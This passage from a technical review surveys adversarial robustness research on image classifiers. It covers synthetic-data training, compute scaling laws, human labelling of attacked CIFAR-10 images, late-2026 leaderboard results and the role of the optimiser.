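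Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Some blame label noise or particular groups of training examples, and the 2025 paper looks at features that several classes share. In Lee and Chung's theory, a network memorises the noise in images that are too difficult for it, so network size is also part of the cause.

### Adding synthetic images

If too little data is the obstacle, more training images should help. The largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2020 have come with millions of synthetic images made by generative models. The table shows robust accuracies from RobustBench for three architectures, ordered from smallest to largest.

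| Synthetic images added | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.1% |
| 1 million (2021) | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million (2021) | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 million, better generator (2023) | – | 67.3% | – |
| 50 million, better generator (2023) | – | – | 70.7% |

The smallest network trained with 100 million synthetic images was more robust than the largest network trained without any. Size also helps, since the largest network was 7.5 points ahead of the smallest when both were trained with 1 million synthetic images. The rows come from different papers, which also changed other parts of training, so the differences between rows are not due only to data.

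In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the same vision transformer with the same objective, optimiser and number of passes and varying only the share of synthetic images. Without synthetic images, it correctly classified 56.9% of test images under a 40-step PGD attack. With 50% synthetic images it reached 71.3%, and with 90% it reached 73.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%, so a shortage of data also caused much of this network's loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training.

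Longer training kept helping when most of the images were synthetic. A transformer with a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. Wu, Song and colleagues tested the final network each time, without early stopping, so robust overfitting was evidently no longer a serious problem. But it may still occur at larger scale. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that oscillations in the loss led to overfitting on ImageNet, and they had to change the training procedure to limit the overfitting.

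These results complicate the data-shortage explanation. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10's own training images, so RobustBench lists the networks as using no extra data. Training a generator and then applying adversarial training is therefore a more elaborate algorithm for learning from the same 50,000 images. If it reaches over 70%, those images contain enough information to reach that level, and the 57% from ordinary adversarial training was a limit of the method.

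Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the synthetic images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. If so, the networks would be less robust on new photographs from another source.

More data helps much less without a robust objective, as Carmon and colleagues found with unlabelled images. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and finds that robustness grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. But its tests use random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, which are easier to withstand than perturbations optimised against the network.

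### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size and data work together. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfectly realistic images, their formula for the test loss is

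$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that they estimated from the results. This loss combines clean and adversarial performance. A larger network reduces only the term with $N$, and more images reduce only the term with $D$. Neither affects $E$.

The best network size for a given amount of computation grows as the computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as the computation to the power 0.52. With ten times the computation, the best network should therefore have about three times as many parameters and train on 3.3 times as many images. The fitted exponents also imply that network size and data limit robustness about equally at the best allocation, with the network-size term making up 48% of the reducible loss and the data term 52%.

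Earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of computation used to train them. A network with 79 million parameters scored about 1 point higher than the previous WideResNet-70-16, which had 267 million, when trained with the same computation on more images. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, using 300 million different synthetic images and over $10^{21}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

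They estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. Running that many would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time about 3,000 years. The estimate extends the fitted curve to about a billion times the computation of their best network, so a small error in the exponents would change the result greatly.

It also applies only to the architecture and training method used. On the provably hard tasks, no fast algorithm learns a useful robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks correctly classify nearly three quarters of attacked images, compared with 10% for guessing. The strict prediction of the computational explanation therefore fails for most images. The remaining images may be intractable or may need a better method.

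### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

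They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the class on their labels. An image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) were right. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

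The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set and 28% of the network's errors, so they explain only a minority of its failures. The paper's figure of roughly 10% is the human error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that people can recognise.

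The human figures are rough because they come from three labellers on the research team. They also depend on which network the attack targeted, since the perturbations were designed to fool that network rather than people.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. This is true of a classifier that labels images as people do, but the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when an attack has made the image look like something else. If all possible images are as well separated as the ones Yang and colleagues measured, a nearest-class classifier would keep the original label on such images. It could therefore score above 90%, but only by labeling some images differently from people.

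### The best results as of late 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues has the highest accuracy that has held up under stronger attacks. MeanSparse, which modifies that network after training, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.1%.

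In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher result, which the leaderboard doesn't include. Their largest transformer, trained with 50 million synthetic images, reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for changes of up to 8/255. Transformers are built very differently from WideResNets, so the limits predicted by WideResNet scaling laws don't necessarily apply to them.

On ImageNet, the highest accuracy that Bunzel lists under AutoAttack is 62.1%, for changes of up to 4/255, also from a MeanSparse network. This figure may also be too high, since a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Wu, Huang and colleagues report 71.5% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with synthetic data. The two ImageNet results are directly comparable only if both attacks had the same size limit.

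Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones. Where Bunzel could compare the two using exactly the same architecture, the gap averaged 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Isolating the optimiser

The record on CIFAR-10 has risen far above the 44.0% that RobustBench gives for Mądry and colleagues' network, but almost everything about training has changed too. Bartoldson and colleagues still used a form of gradient descent, but with a deeper and wider network, hundreds of millions of synthetic images and the TRADES objective. They also averaged the weights during training and softened the labels, so that the correct class no longer had all the probability. We can't tell from the total improvement how much any one of these changes contributed.

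Wu, Song and colleagues changed only the optimiser, comparing stochastic gradient descent with Lion. Lion uses only the signs of averaged gradients, so each step changes every weight by the same amount, apart from a weight penalty. For WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 67.3% with gradient descent and 67.4% with Lion. The transformer reached 71.3% robust accuracy with Lion. With gradient descent, even its clean accuracy was only 75.1%, and they give no robust accuracy for it. Gradient descent failed to train the transformer well, which is a different problem from finding a fragile network among many that fit the data.

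Fast adversarial training gives a closer parallel to that problem. It saves time by using a faster attack, usually a single gradient step, but sometimes the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a fast method that collapses like this in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse. With a safeguard that monitors training, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same architecture, data and objective can thus produce a robust network or a fragile one, depending on the path training takes.

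That is direct evidence that the course of optimisation matters on real images, but it concerns an adversarial objective with a weak attack. For standard training, the benchmark is almost useless for comparing optimisers. A network whose robust radius is 0.002 at every image and one whose radius is 0.006 both score 0% at 0.031. Ignoring constants, this threefold difference is about what the theorems on averaging predict for ten clusters.
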